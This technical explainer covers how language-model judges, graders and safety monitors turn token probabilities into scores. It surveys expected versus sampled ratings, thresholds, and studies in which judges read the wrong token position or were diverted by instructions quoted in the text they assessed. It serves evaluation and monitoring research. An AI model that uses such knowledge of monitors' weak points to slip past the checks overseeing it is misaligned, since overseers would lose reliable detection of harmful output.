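# Probability-weighted and sampled scores from language model judges and safety monitors

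## How a language model judge produces a score

A language model judge is a language model prompted or trained to assess text, usually text written by another language model. Developers use judges when no simple program can determine, for example, how coherent a summary is or whether a reply helps with a crime, and when paying people to read every output would cost too much. The judge receives instructions and the text, then writes a score or a verdict.

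Before a language model judge writes a score, it assigns a probability to every score it could write. A program can use the score the judge writes, or it can read the probabilities and use them to compute a weighted average of the possible scores. These two methods sometimes rank the same responses differently, which matters when the scores are used to train another model or trigger an alarm.

### Graders and monitors

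A judge is called a grader when its score is used to train another model. OpenAI's *Graders*, a guide to evaluation and fine-tuning tools that the company is now phasing out, describes a grader that reads an answer and returns a numeric result with a list of reasoning steps. In reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, that result becomes the reward, which training is meant to increase. The guide recommends a smooth score over a pass/fail result, though its sample prompt permits only 0, 0.5 and 1. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI graders* describes one grader that returns a number between 0 and 1 and another that sorts text into categories and returns pass or fail.

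A monitor is a judge that scores outputs, or whole runs of an AI agent, for signs of harm or misbehaviour. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) studied monitors that work as the text is being generated. The monitor receives a safety signal at each step and raises an alarm the first time the signal falls below a fixed value. The alarm can stop the generation or trigger a check by a stronger checker or a human reviewer. In one experiment the signal came from Llama Guard, a model that Meta trained to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. After each turn, the researchers gave Llama Guard the conversation so far and recorded the probability of its "safe" token, which gave the monitor a continuous signal instead of a "safe" or "unsafe" label.

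### One item, two items, yes or no

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) distinguishes several ways to prompt a judge. In pointwise scoring, the judge sees one text at a time and rates it on a scale from 1 to some maximum. In pairwise scoring, it sees two texts in one prompt and rates both. In pairwise ranking, it only states which of the two is better. Judges tend to favour a text because of its position in the prompt, so Wang and colleagues ran the judge twice for both pairwise formats, once in each order, and combined the results.

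A judge can also answer a yes/no question about a single text. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) had open-weight models solve mathematics problems and then judge whether their own solutions were correct.

The choice of format limits how people can use the answer. A pointwise score or a yes/no probability applies to a single item, so a monitor can compare it with a fixed alarm level, and a reviewer can sort ten thousand items by it. A pairwise verdict only compares two responses, so it can help someone choose the better of two drafts, but a monitor can't use it to judge a single output.

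### Tokens, temperature and log-probabilities

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are chunks such as a word, part of a word or a digit. To produce the next token, the model computes a number $z_i$ (a logit) for every token $i$ in its vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$p_i = \exp(z_i/T) \,/\, \sum_j \exp(z_j/T)$

These probabilities are the next-token distribution. The generating program draws a token from it, appends the token to the text, and has the model compute a new distribution for the next position.

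$T$ is the temperature, which the user sets. At $T = 1$, the program samples from the model's distribution unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the most likely tokens. By convention, "temperature 0" means always taking the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

Now suppose that a judge's prompt ends with a request for a score from 1 to 10, and that the number comes next. Most of the probability then falls on the tokens for the permitted scores. Those probabilities, rescaled if necessary so that they add up to 1, are the score distribution. (Real judges are less tidy. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, found judges that often open with something other than a verdict, and in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) the judge split two-digit scores over two tokens, so that reading only the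 first token turned an 85 into an 8.)

When services that run models for customers report these probabilities, they report them as log-probabilities, or logprobs. A token with probability 0.40 has a natural log-probability of about −0.92, and exponentiating that recovers the 0.40. Logarithms are convenient because the probability of a string is a product over its tokens, and logarithms turn the product into a sum. According to OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), an archived guide for programmers, the company's interface at the time returned the log-probability of each output token, plus those of up to five of the most likely tokens at each position. If a judge spreads its probability over four or five scores, one call is enough to reconstruct nearly the whole score distribution.

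### Three readings of one distribution

The following numbers are invented. A judge rates two responses separately on a scale from 1 to 10, and its probabilities come out like this:

| | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Greedy rating | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 7 | 7.55 |
| Response B | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 7 | 7.00 |

The greedy rating is the most likely score, which the judge writes at temperature 0. It doesn't reflect how probable the other scores were. Responses A and B tie at 7, even though the judge put half of its probability on 8 or 9 for A and only a quarter for B.

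A sampled rating is one random draw from the distribution. With one draw for each response, A scores higher if its rating is 7 and B's is 6 (0.40 × 0.30), if its rating is 8 and B's is lower (0.35 × 0.75), or if its rating is 9 and B's is lower (0.15 × 0.95). The total probability is 52.5%. B scores higher 18.75% of the time, and the remaining 28.75% are ties. Greedy and sampled ratings are both written scores, since a program takes them from the judge's text.

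The expected score is the mean of the distribution, with each score weighted by its probability. For A that is 6 × 0.10 + 7 × 0.40 + 8 × 0.35 + 9 × 0.15 = 7.55, and the same sum for B gives 7.00. A now leads by 0.55, and this lead doesn't depend on random sampling.

Sampled ratings average out to the expected score over many draws, but a single draw is noisy. The standard deviation is about 0.86 for A and 0.84 for B, which is larger than the gap between their expected scores. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 also raises the probability that A receives a 7 from 40% to about 51%, so "a sampled rating" without further detail should mean one drawn at temperature 1.

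This does not show that A is the better response. Wang and colleagues test judges against human preferences, giving a judge 1 point for picking the preferred response, half a point for a tie and nothing for the wrong pick. If people prefer A, the expected score gets 1 point, the greedy ratings get 0.5, and single samples get about 0.67 on average. If people prefer B, those figures are 0, 0.5 and about 0.33. So averaging helps only if the probability away from the peak contains information about quality, which Wang and colleagues tested experimentally.

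A yes/no judge can be read in the same ways. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the expected score is the probability of "yes". Gulati and Wunder compute it by adding the probabilities of all tokens that express a yes, including different spellings, and dividing by the total for yes and no together. They describe the sampled verdict as a one-bit degradation of this number. For example, a solution with a 55% chance of "yes" and one with a 99% chance will usually both come out as "yes", which loses their order. *RLBFF* (2025), a work on training rewards, instead uses the log-probability of "Yes" minus the log-probability of "No". Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 2.2, and equal probabilities give 0. If yes and no have one token each, this difference ranks items in the same order as Gulati and Wunder's score but spaces them differently.

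### G-Eval and the problem of ties

*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023), a paper on rating machine-written summaries and dialogue, made probability-weighted scores widely known. The judge, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, received a task description, the criteria and a list of evaluation steps that a language model had generated beforehand. It then filled in a form with a score, for example from 1 to 5 for coherence.

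Liu and colleagues noticed two faults in the scores that came back. On some tasks one digit dominated, such as 3 on a 1 to 5 scale, so the scores varied little and could correlate only weakly with human ratings. And the models usually wrote whole numbers even when the prompt explicitly asked for decimals, which produced many ties between texts of slightly different quality. Their remedy was to weight each permitted score $s_i$ by its probability:

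$\text{score} = \sum_i p(s_i) \times s_i$

In the paper's illustration, a summary gets a coherence score of 2.59, which a judge writing only integers could not give. GPT-4 did not return token probabilities at the time, so Liu and colleagues sampled 20 ratings from it at temperature 1 and used the frequency of each rating to estimate its probability.

Safety researchers have since used the same formula. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses GPT-4o to rate, from 0 to 100, how well a response accords with human values. If GPT-4o assigns 60% probability to 30 and 40% to 40, the score is 34.

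### Reward models with a numeric output

Some scoring models compute a score directly instead of writing it as text. Reward models, which score responses so that training can reward the better ones, were first built this way, by replacing the last stage of a language model. *RRC* (2026) describes this older design: the model reads the prompt and response together, and a linear projection maps the internal representation in its final layer to one real number. Because the design has no score tokens, there is no score distribution to average over, and exact ties between different responses should be rare.

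The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) calls these models discriminative. Developers often train them on pairs of responses with the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that people prefer response A to response B at $1/(1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)})$, where $r$ is the reward. This formula depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 5 to every reward would leave the probabilities unchanged. A reward of 3.2 therefore has no meaning on its own, whereas a written rubric is meant to give a score like "7 out of 10" a meaning.

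Pan and colleagues contrast this design with generative reward models, which keep the language model's ordinary output and use it either to write a critique, as judges do, or to supply token probabilities as the score. According to the survey, discriminative models give no reasons for their scores, and fitting the new output layer can damage what the model learned earlier, making it worse at handling unfamiliar material. A judge that supplies an expected score has features of both designs. It works from a prompt and can give reasons for its score, which is still continuous.

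### Thresholds, error rates and review

To turn a score into a decision, people usually set a threshold, a value at which the system acts. If high scores mean danger, the monitor flags everything at or above the threshold. (With a signal such as Llama Guard's probability of "safe", low values mean danger and the direction reverses.)

The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that a monitor flags at a given threshold. Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of harmful items that it flags. If a monitor flags 30 of 1,000 harmless outputs and 15 of 20 harmful ones, its false positive rate is 3% and its recall is 75%. Schirmer and colleagues call these the false alarm rate and power. A stricter threshold lowers the false positive rate but risks lowering recall.

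AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score separates harmful items from harmless ones, without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with a tie counting as one half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and random guessing gives 0.5.

A judge's scores are calibrated if they match observed frequencies. For example, about 80% of the solutions that a calibrated judge rates 80% likely to be correct are correct. Badly calibrated scores can still rank every item correctly.

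An audit budget is the number or share of items that people can review. Gulati and Wunder treat spending it as a ranking problem. Reviewers take the answers with the lowest correctness scores until the budget runs out, and recall is the share of all wrong answers that they catch. Only the order of the scores affects which answers they review, so the scores do not need to be calibrated for this purpose. If several answers are tied at the cutoff, Gulati and Wunder fill the remaining places at random from among them.

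## How an expected score is computed from token probabilities

G-Eval's weighted average is a simple formula, but to apply it, a program must identify where in the reply the score will appear and which tokens represent each score. A mistake in either still produces a plausible number, because a weighted mean can be computed from almost any set of probabilities.

*Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient* (Lin, 2026) describes the computation in detail. Lin had 11 open-weight models read 189 interviews and rate the interviewees on the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire that scores eight symptoms from 0 to 3 and adds them up. Lin took every rating from token probabilities instead of having the models write one.

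### Finding the position and the tokens

The program has to read the distribution at the position of the score. If a judge opens with "The summary is", the distribution at its first token has little to do with the choice between 4 and 5. The program can let the judge write its reply, then find the number and read the probabilities at that position. It can also prefill the reply by supplying the first words and letting the model continue from there. Lin prefilled "Answer:" for single symptoms and "Score:" for totals.

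When a judge writes out its reasoning before giving a score, the probabilities of the possible scores depend on that reasoning, and a second run with different reasoning would give different probabilities. Lin left the reasoning block of one such model empty, so its ratings came directly after the prefilled words.

The next step is to collect the tokens that stand for each score. A vocabulary often contains both "4" and " 4" (with a leading space) as separate tokens, and a judge can put probability on both. Lin added up the forms with and without the space. Suppose that a judge rates coherence from 1 to 5 and has these probabilities at the score position (the numbers are invented):

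| Token | " 4" | "4" | " 3" | "3" | " 5" | " The" | line break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Score 4 gets 0.46 + 0.04 = 0.50, score 3 gets 0.30 and score 5 gets 0.10. Together they hold 0.90. Dividing each by 0.90 gives 0.556, 0.333 and 0.111, and the mean is 3.78. In symbols, if $V_s$ is the set of tokens that stand for score $s$, and $p(t \mid c)$ is the probability of token $t$ after the prompt and any prefilled words $c$, then

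$m_s = \sum_{t \in V_s} p(t \mid c), \qquad m = \sum_s m_s, \qquad \text{expected score} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_s s \, m_s$

If we did not divide by $m$, the result would be 3.40, because the 10% of probability on " The" and the line break would count as a score of zero.

Building the sets $V_s$ by matching the beginnings of tokens is risky. Gulati and Wunder found that, for their yes/no judge, a naive prefix rule matched 765 tokens in the vocabulary of Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google, to "NO", including " not" and " November". This hardly affected their results, as prefix matching and exact matching gave AUROCs within 0.0011 of each other in every setting. Prefix matching is riskier on a numeric scale, because a rule that accepts every token beginning with "1" would count "10" and "100" as 1, and a judge on a 0 to 100 scale may well assign probability to those tokens.

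Code can also look up the wrong token. Some tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, put a word-boundary marker before any string tokenised on its own. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, studied failures of this kind in small open-weight models. When they tokenised each permitted answer separately for Mistral-7B, the answers appeared to have a total probability of 0.45, but that was the probability of the marker they shared. When they tokenised the answers as continuations of the prompt, the total fell to about 0.000004.

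### The probability left over

Lin kept the total $m$ from before the division as a measure of how well the model complied with the answer format. This total is worth storing with every score because the renormalised mean doesn't show it. If the scores 4, 3 and 5 had probabilities of 0.0005, 0.0003 and 0.0001 in the example above, the mean would still be 3.78, although the judge was almost certain to write something else.

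Guo and colleagues call this total the option mass. They compute it by adding the probabilities of the permitted answers' first tokens, counting each distinct token once because several answers can share a first token. On one prompt, all five permitted answers began with the same space token, so adding the probabilities answer by answer gave 4.985 instead of the correct 0.997. Even the correct total did not help choose among the five answers, because it was the probability of the space token they shared.

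They treat a median option mass below 0.5 as a failure. This threshold is a convention, but below it, most of the probability at that position lies on tokens that can't begin a permitted answer. When option mass is low, the score with the highest renormalised probability may also differ from what the judge would write. Lin makes the same point about the most-likely-option rule, which takes the top permitted answer even when greedy decoding would produce something different.

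### Scores that take several tokens

So far each score has been a single token. Many tokenisers split numbers into digits, and then "1" is both a complete score and the beginning of "10". Besides multiplying the probabilities of a number's tokens, the program therefore needs the probability that the number ends there. For a score $s$ written as tokens $t_1, \dots, t_k$, this gives

$P(s \mid c) = \left[\prod_{j=1}^{k} p(t_j \mid c, t_1, \dots, t_{j-1})\right] \times \left[1 - \sum_{d \in D} p(d \mid c, t_1, \dots, t_k)\right]$

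where $D$ is the set of tokens that begin with a digit. The second bracket is the stop condition.

For example, take a scale from 1 to 10 on which a judge gives "1" a probability of 0.30, "8" 0.40 and "9" 0.30. After "1", the next token is "0" with probability 0.40 and something other than a digit with probability 0.60. So the score 1 has probability 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18 and the score 10 has 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12, and the expected score is 7.28. A program that reads only the first token would take all 0.30 as votes for 1 and report 6.20. One that includes "10" but forgets the stop condition counts the 0.12 twice, once for each score, and gets 6.61 after renormalising. (The rule also files "8.5" under 8, since a decimal point is not a digit, so the prompt should ask for whole numbers.)

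Lin used this formula for ratings in which the model gave the total directly, as a number from 0 to 24. The code, which Lin had fixed in advance, mistakenly applied the stop condition only to numbers that could begin a longer permitted number, so 2 received the factor and 17 did not. Lin then rescored 25 participants with four models under both the mistaken rule and the correct one. The expected totals changed by at most 0.008 points and no screening decision changed, presumably because a model that has written 17 on a scale up to 24 rarely adds a third digit. Re-running the same prompts in different batches had a larger effect because of ordinary numerical noise. It changed the expected total by a median of 0.003 points but by 0.68 in one case, and it changed one of 500 decisions.

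A closing tag can also serve as the stop condition. In *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, Yan, Wang and Pan (2026) had models label logical statements as true, false or unknown, and scored each label as a full string that ended with a closing answer tag. For one true statement, the log-probabilities of the three strings were −5.89 for true, −6.18 for false and −3.49 for unknown. Exponentiating and renormalising gives unknown 86%, true 8% and false 6%. Before renormalising, the three strings had a combined probability of only about 3.5%.

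That example was typical. On 1,000 such statements, with equal numbers of each label, Qwen3.5-9B (an open-weight model from Alibaba) ranked "unknown" first 999 times, so its accuracy was at chance. Scoring only the first token of each label gave 57%, so the later tokens, including the tag, had changed the ranking. Dividing each string's score by its length did not help. Adding one constant to the score for "true" and another to the score for "false" raised accuracy to 60%. Yan and colleagues fitted those constants without any correct labels, assuming only that the three labels were equally common. A multi-token score can therefore favour particular labels regardless of the item, and an expected score computed from it would have the same bias.

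Computing these products requires more than one next-token distribution. The probability of "85" depends on the distribution after "8", and the probability of "72" depends on the one after "7". With an open-weight model, a program can evaluate every branch. Lin did this by encoding each transcript once and running all the possible answers from there. An interface that returns alternative tokens only along the text the judge wrote gives the second-digit distribution for only one first digit. If every score on the scale is a single token, one distribution is enough.

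### When the interface returns twenty tokens

Commercial interfaces limit how many alternative tokens they return per position. Gulati and Wunder give 20 as the typical number, which is plenty for a yes/no question. When they recomputed their scores from the top 20 tokens alone, AUROC changed by less than 0.0001 in all six of their settings. In four settings, at least one verdict token was always among the 20. In the worst case, neither verdict token appeared on 7 of 4,883 items, which they scored as 0.5.

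A scale from 0 to 100 has 101 permitted scores, and a judge can spread its probability over more of them than the interface returns. Suppose that each score is one token, that the visible scores hold a total probability of 0.97, and that the sum of each visible score times its probability is 80.51. The renormalised mean is 80.51 / 0.97 = 83.0. This is an estimate, because the program can't see where the other 0.03 went. If all of it sits on valid scores, the lowest possible mean puts it on 0, which adds nothing and leaves 80.51. The highest puts it on 100, which adds 3 and gives 83.51. In general, on a scale from $s_{\min}$ to $s_{\max}$, with visible weighted sum $S$ and visible mass $m$,

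$S + (1-m)\,s_{\min} \;\le\; \text{true mean} \;\le\; S + (1-m)\,s_{\max}$

If the missing 0.03 of probability belongs to words instead of scores, 83.0 is the exact mean given that the judge writes a score. If it is split between words and scores, that mean still falls between 80.51 and 83.51.

The interval is 3 points wide because 3% of the probability is missing on a 100-point scale, so a program can set a limit on the missing probability in advance. It can also narrow the interval, since no hidden token can be more likely than the least likely visible one. Suppose the visible tokens are the scores from 75 to 94, and the least likely of them has probability 0.002. The missing 0.03 must then cover at least 15 other scores. The mean is 80.72 if the missing probability is spread evenly over the lowest 15 scores, and 82.94 if it is spread evenly over the highest 15 that are not already visible.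 The renormalised mean of 83.0 is therefore slightly too high, provided that all the hidden tokens are scores.

A score that is missing from the list has a small probability, but not necessarily zero. The exception is when a program reads the wrong position, because the permitted answers can then be absent from the list for every item. Guo and colleagues found this with AlpacaEval, a widely used program in which a judge picks the better of two replies. Its code looks for the verdict among five returned tokens. With Mistral-7B and falcon-7b, the formatting around the prompt omitted a final space, so the models were about to write that space. The verdict tokens were not among the five on any of 64 items.

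### Yes/no probabilities and log-odds

For a yes/no judge, with $P_{\text{yes}}$ and $P_{\text{no}}$ as the summed probabilities of the tokens for each answer, the normalised probability and its log-odds are

$q = \frac{P_{\text{yes}}}{P_{\text{yes}} + P_{\text{no}}}, \qquad \log\frac{q}{1-q} = \log P_{\text{yes}} - \log P_{\text{no}}$

If "yes" has probability 0.60 and "no" has 0.20, then $q$ is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75 and the log-odds are about 1.10. Renormalising doesn't change the log-odds, because it divides both probabilities by the same total, which cancels in their ratio.

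*Tackling prediction tasks in relational databases with LLMs* (2024), which takes its predictions from the probability of a "1" token, cites a general result that if the probabilities are right, any strictly increasing function of the probability of the positive class gives the best possible AUROC. This covers both the probability itself and its log-odds. The two space scores differently, most of all near 0 and 1. Moving from 0.50 to 0.51 changes the log-odds by 0.04, while moving from 0.98 to 0.99 changes them by 0.70. In the experiments of Gulati and Wunder, between 68% and 96% of the scores lay within 0.02 of 0 or 1, so on most items log-odds would show differences that rounding the probability to two decimals would hide. Spacing also matters to anyone who averages scores across items or uses them as rewards.

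The raw probability of "yes", without the division, can rank items quite differently. lm-polygraph, a library for measuring how sure a model is of its answers, shows the model a question and a proposed answer, offers the labels "(A) True" and "(B) False", and reads the log-probability of the token "True". Guo and colleagues split this number into two parts:

$\log P(\text{True}) = \log M + \log R$

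$M$ is the total probability of "True" and "False", and $R$ is the share of that total that belongs to "True". Only $R$ depends on how the probability is split between the two words. On multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, one 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 had a smaller $M$ when its answer was correct. $R$ alone separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.674, but the library's score, which includes $M$, had an AUROC of 0.423, which is worse than guessing.

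The difference was larger on 500 trivia questions. Averaged over three Qwen3 models, the AUROC was 0.473 for the library's score and 0.860 for the renormalised score. Renormalising hides a low total probability in another setting, but here it corrected the ranking.

### When the judge is about to write something else

A judge's prompt usually quotes the text being assessed, which can contain its own instructions. The main experiment in *Scoring the Wrong Question* tests this case. A model is given a short note about a passage, followed by a multiple-choice question that ends with an instruction to reply with A, B, C or D. The model is then asked how many of 100 readers who saw only the note would answer correctly, and must reply with 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90. Guo and colleagues read the probabilities of those five numbers at the first token of the reply.

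In a test of 120 such prompts on Qwen3-4B, the most likely first token was an answer letter 118 times. The combined probability of the five numbers had a median of about $1.4 \times 10^{-15}$. When the researchers let the model write freely, it typically answered the quoted question and then gave its forecast, for example "A" on one line and "50" on the next. The model could follow the instruction to forecast, but the program read the probabilities at the first token, where the model was still answering the quoted question. Over 240 passages and three Qwen3 models, the renormalised forecasts predicted whether the reader would be right with an average AUROC of 0.493, indistinguishable from chance.

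Deleting the quoted instruction from the prompt eliminated the answer letters on the three Qwen3 models, which showed that the instruction had caused them. Keeping the instruction but prefilling the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the median combined probability of the five numbers above 99.9% and the average AUROC to 0.615. The repaired program reads the model's forecast, but that forecast is still weak. Its mean squared error was 0.254, slightly worse than the 0.250 that a constant forecast of 50% would have scored.

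Guo and colleagues also tested G-Eval's own prompts on seven open-weight models with between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters. They used 100 news articles with 16 summaries each and all four of G-Eval's criteria (coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance), which makes 44,800 readings. The most likely next token was never a permitted score. G-Eval's prompt ends with the name of the criterion and a colon, with no space after it. In a separate check of the coherence prompt on Qwen3-4B, the digits 1 to 5 together had a median of 0.001% of the probability. The space token had 99%, and a digit would presumably have come after it.

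Even so, the scores' rank correlation with human ratings ranged from −0.06 to 0.63 across the 28 combinations of model and criterion. Scoring the space and the digit together as one sequence raised the correlation in 19 combinations and lowered it in 9, with changes ranging from −0.08 to +0.22. So the probabilities of digits in the far tail of the distribution often carried some of the information that digit probabilities at the correct position would have carried.

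The count of zero applies to using the published prompt with a small open-weight model and reading the digit probabilities directly after the colon. It does not refute the original G-Eval results, because Liu and colleagues sampled complete ratings from GPT-4 and counted them, and a space before the digit makes no difference to a program that parses text. A chat version of the prompt from G-Eval's code repository also failed. On the four models where Guo and colleagues could test it without a missing space or a shared first token, the digits held less than half of the probability.

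A low option mass therefore shows that the program is reading tokens the judge is unlikely to write, but it can't show whether scores computed from those tokens still rank items better than chance. The forecasts ranked at chance, some G-Eval scores ranked fairly well, and the renormalised true/false scores ranked very well even though their median mass was below one ten-millionth. These cases could be distinguished only by comparing the scores with known outcomes. Guo and colleagues recommend starting with easier checks, which are measuring the mass, looking at the most likely token, and reading what the model writes when nothing restricts it. These checks need repeating after adding a space or prefilled words, because the change can make all the answers start with the same token.

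Written verdicts can go wrong in the same way. OpenCompass, a collection of evaluation programs, has a judge grade multiple-choice answers by writing A for correct or B for incorrect, with the original lettered question in the prompt. Guo and colleagues ran it with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the judge and reordered the choices in the quoted question. The judge gave the wrong verdict in 44 of 500 cases when the right answer's letter matched that verdict, but only once when the right answer was C or D. Every reply in the original order had parsed as a valid verdict, so nothing in the output revealed the errors.

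### Mean, median or the chance of reaching a cutoff

Once the distribution is right, the program still has to reduce it to one number, and the mean is only one candidate. Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs*, derive the best number from the way in which errors will be counted. Suppose that $Y$ is the rating a person would give and that the judge's distribution describes it correctly. If only an exact match counts, the best prediction is the most likely score, which is what greedy decoding aims for. If errors count by their square, the best prediction is the mean $\mu$, because for any prediction $v$

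$E[(Y-v)^2] = \text{Var}(Y) + (\mu - v)^2$

and only the last term depends on $v$. If errors count by their absolute size, the best prediction is the median. Raising $v$ a little adds to the error for every rating below it and subtracts the same amount for every rating above it, and the two balance when half of the probability lies on each side.

In their example, a model rating a one-line product review gives one star a probability of 0.3, three stars 0.3 and five stars 0.4. The most likely score is 5, the median is 3 and the mean is 3.2. All three correctly summarize the distribution, and each is best under a different measure of error.

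When items belong to two classes, ranking them by the probability of the positive class gives the best AUROC. For ordered ratings, Lukasik and colleagues cite a proof that ranking by the expected score is best when the penalty for putting two items in the wrong order equals the difference between their true ratings. This supports using the expected score for ranking in general, since placing a 2 above a 9 is usually worse than placing an 8 above a 9.

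Their list of rules does not cover when to raise an alarm, but the same reasoning applies. Let $q$ be the probability that the true rating reaches the level at which someone should act. If a false alarm has a loss of $a$ and a missed case has a loss of $b$, raising the alarm has an expected loss of $a(1-q)$ and not raising it has an expected loss of $bq$. Raising the alarm has the lower expected loss when $q > a/(a+b)$. If a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should act at any probability above 10%. The monitor should therefore compute the summed probability of all scores at or above the cutoff, which the mean score can't replace.

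Two items with the same mean show why. A judge rates both for harm on a scale from 1 to 10, and scores of 8 or more call for action:

| Score distribution | Mean | Median | Probability of 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 or 9, equally likely | 5 | any value from 1 to 9 | 0.5 |

A monitor that thresholds the mean flags either both items or neither. The first is a mild case that the judge scores with high confidence. The second is either harmless or severe, and a person should look at it if the judge's probabilities are roughly right. The median does not help with the second item, because every value from 1 to 9 has an expected absolute error of 4.

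These rules depend on the judge's probabilities being right. Lukasik and colleagues defend this assumption as a reasonable approximation for models trained to predict the next token, because that training rewards accurate probabilities. Judges have usually been trained further, which can change their probabilities. *TRACT* (2025), a paper on training judges to give numerical scores, warns that the mean can have a large error even when a model has been fine-tuned on the right scores in the usual way. As a remedy, it describes training on the squared error of the mean. Lukasik and colleagues found it useful to sharpen the distribution before averaging, with an effective temperature of ¼. For response A in the previous section's example, this would move the expected score from 7.55 to about 7.39, closer to the greedy rating of 7. The cutoff probability is likely to be more sensitive than the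 mean to errors in the judge's probabilities, because it can depend entirely on a small amount of probability at one end of the scale.

Lin summed the expected scores of the eight symptoms and flagged everyone at 10 or more. This sum is the expected total, because the mean of a sum always equals the sum of the means. But the eight separate distributions are not enough to calculate the probability that the total reaches 10, because that also depends on whether the symptoms tend to be high together. Asking for the total directly gives one distribution over the numbers from 0 to 24, which does provide this probability.

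### Cutoffs in safety graders

Safety evaluations use several of these readings, sometimes together. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) measures emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples gives harmful answers on unrelated topics. GPT-4o judges each response, giving separate scores for alignment and coherence. A response counts as emergent misalignment if its alignment score is below 30, its coherence score is above 50, and its topic is outside the fine-tuning data.

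The yes/no topic check prompts a classifier to answer 1 if the response falls within the domain of the fine-tuning data and 0 if it does not, then chooses the token with the higher log-probability. This is equivalent to choosing 1 when its normalised probability exceeds one half, which treats false positives and false negatives as equally bad. The check returns a label even when the two tokens hold little probability, so their combined probability is worth recording here too.

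As with the alarm, applying a cutoff of 30 to an expected alignment score can miss a response that is probably misaligned according to the judge's own probabilities. Suppose a judge puts 55% of its probability on a score of 20 and 45% on a score of 60. The mean is 38, so the response would not count as misaligned, even though a score below 30 has a 55% probability. The greedy rating is 20, so under that method the response would count. To estimate how often a model gives misaligned answers, one could add up the probability below 30 across responses. That would use the judge's uncertainty directly, whereas a cutoff on the mean first classifies each response as misaligned or not.

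Schirmer and colleagues used Llama Guard's probability of "safe" as their monitoring signal. This is already the probability of a single outcome, so a monitor can compare it directly with an alarm level. The raw and normalised probabilities should be nearly equal for a model trained to write only "safe" or "unsafe". They may differ more for a general-purpose model prompted to give the same two answers, because its raw probability of "safe" can fall when it gives more probability to starting with another word.

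## Expected scores compared with single ratings in experiments

Wang and colleagues tested whether expected scores are more accurate than greedy ratings by taking both from the same judges and comparing them with human preferences.

### Four judges on two benchmarks

The judges, all from 2024, were GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B, an open-weight model trained specifically for judging. RewardBench, the larger of the two benchmarks, has 2,985 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response, in four categories (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning). Its overall accuracy is the average of the four category accuracies. MT-Bench has multi-turn questions with human votes on pairs of responses. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on the 1,132 of its 1,814 comparisons in which the voters were unanimous.

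Each judge worked in three formats (pointwise scoring, pairwise scoring and pairwise ranking), both with and without a short explanation before its verdict. Scores ran from 1 to 9. The 24 combinations of judge, format and explanation setting had five results each, and Wang and colleagues counted the mean as more accurate than the greedy rating in 92 of the 120 comparisons. These comparisons reuse the same judges and items, so they are much weaker evidence than 120 independent trials would be.

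The difference was clearest in pointwise scoring, the format that a monitor or a reviewer with a long list of outputs would use. These are the overall RewardBench accuracies, in percent:

| Judge | Greedy, with reasoning | Expected, with reasoning | Greedy, no reasoning | Expected, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 87.4 | 84.0 | 88.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 72.7 | 72.2 | 79.3 |
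| Mistral-7B | 60.4 | 63.8 | 62.7 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3 | 64.6 | 66.0 | 75.2 |

Without reasoning, GPT-4o rose from 80.5% to 83.2% on MT-Bench, and Llama rose from 71.9% to 81.5%. Both judges gained the most in RewardBench's reasoning category (mathematics and code), where GPT-4o rose 7.7 points and Llama 17.1.

### How much of the gain comes from ties

Greedy ratings often tie. On MT-Bench, without reasoning, GPT-4o gave both responses the same greedy rating in 21% of comparisons, and Llama in 45%. Wang and colleagues counted each tie as half a point. The expected score broke the ties and picked the preferred response in 62% of GPT-4o's tied comparisons and 71% of Llama's.

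Suppose that a share $t$ of comparisons tie, that the expected score has accuracy $a$ on them, and that it is more accurate by $d$ on the rest. Then

$\text{gain} = t\,(a - \tfrac{1}{2}) + (1-t)\,d$

For GPT-4o, the first term is 0.21 × 0.12, or 2.5 points, out of a measured gain of 2.7. For Llama, it is 0.45 × 0.21, or 9.5 points, out of 9.6. When the greedy ratings of the two responses differed, they were almost as accurate as the expected scores, so nearly all of the gain came from breaking ties.

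This makes the measured gain depend heavily on how ties are scored. The tie rates make it possible to estimate what the same MT-Bench ratings would have earned under other rules:

| Judge | Greedy, ties count as wrong | Greedy, ties earn half | Greedy, ties count as right | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 70% | 80.5% | about 91% | 83.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 49% | 71.9% | about 94% | 81.5% |

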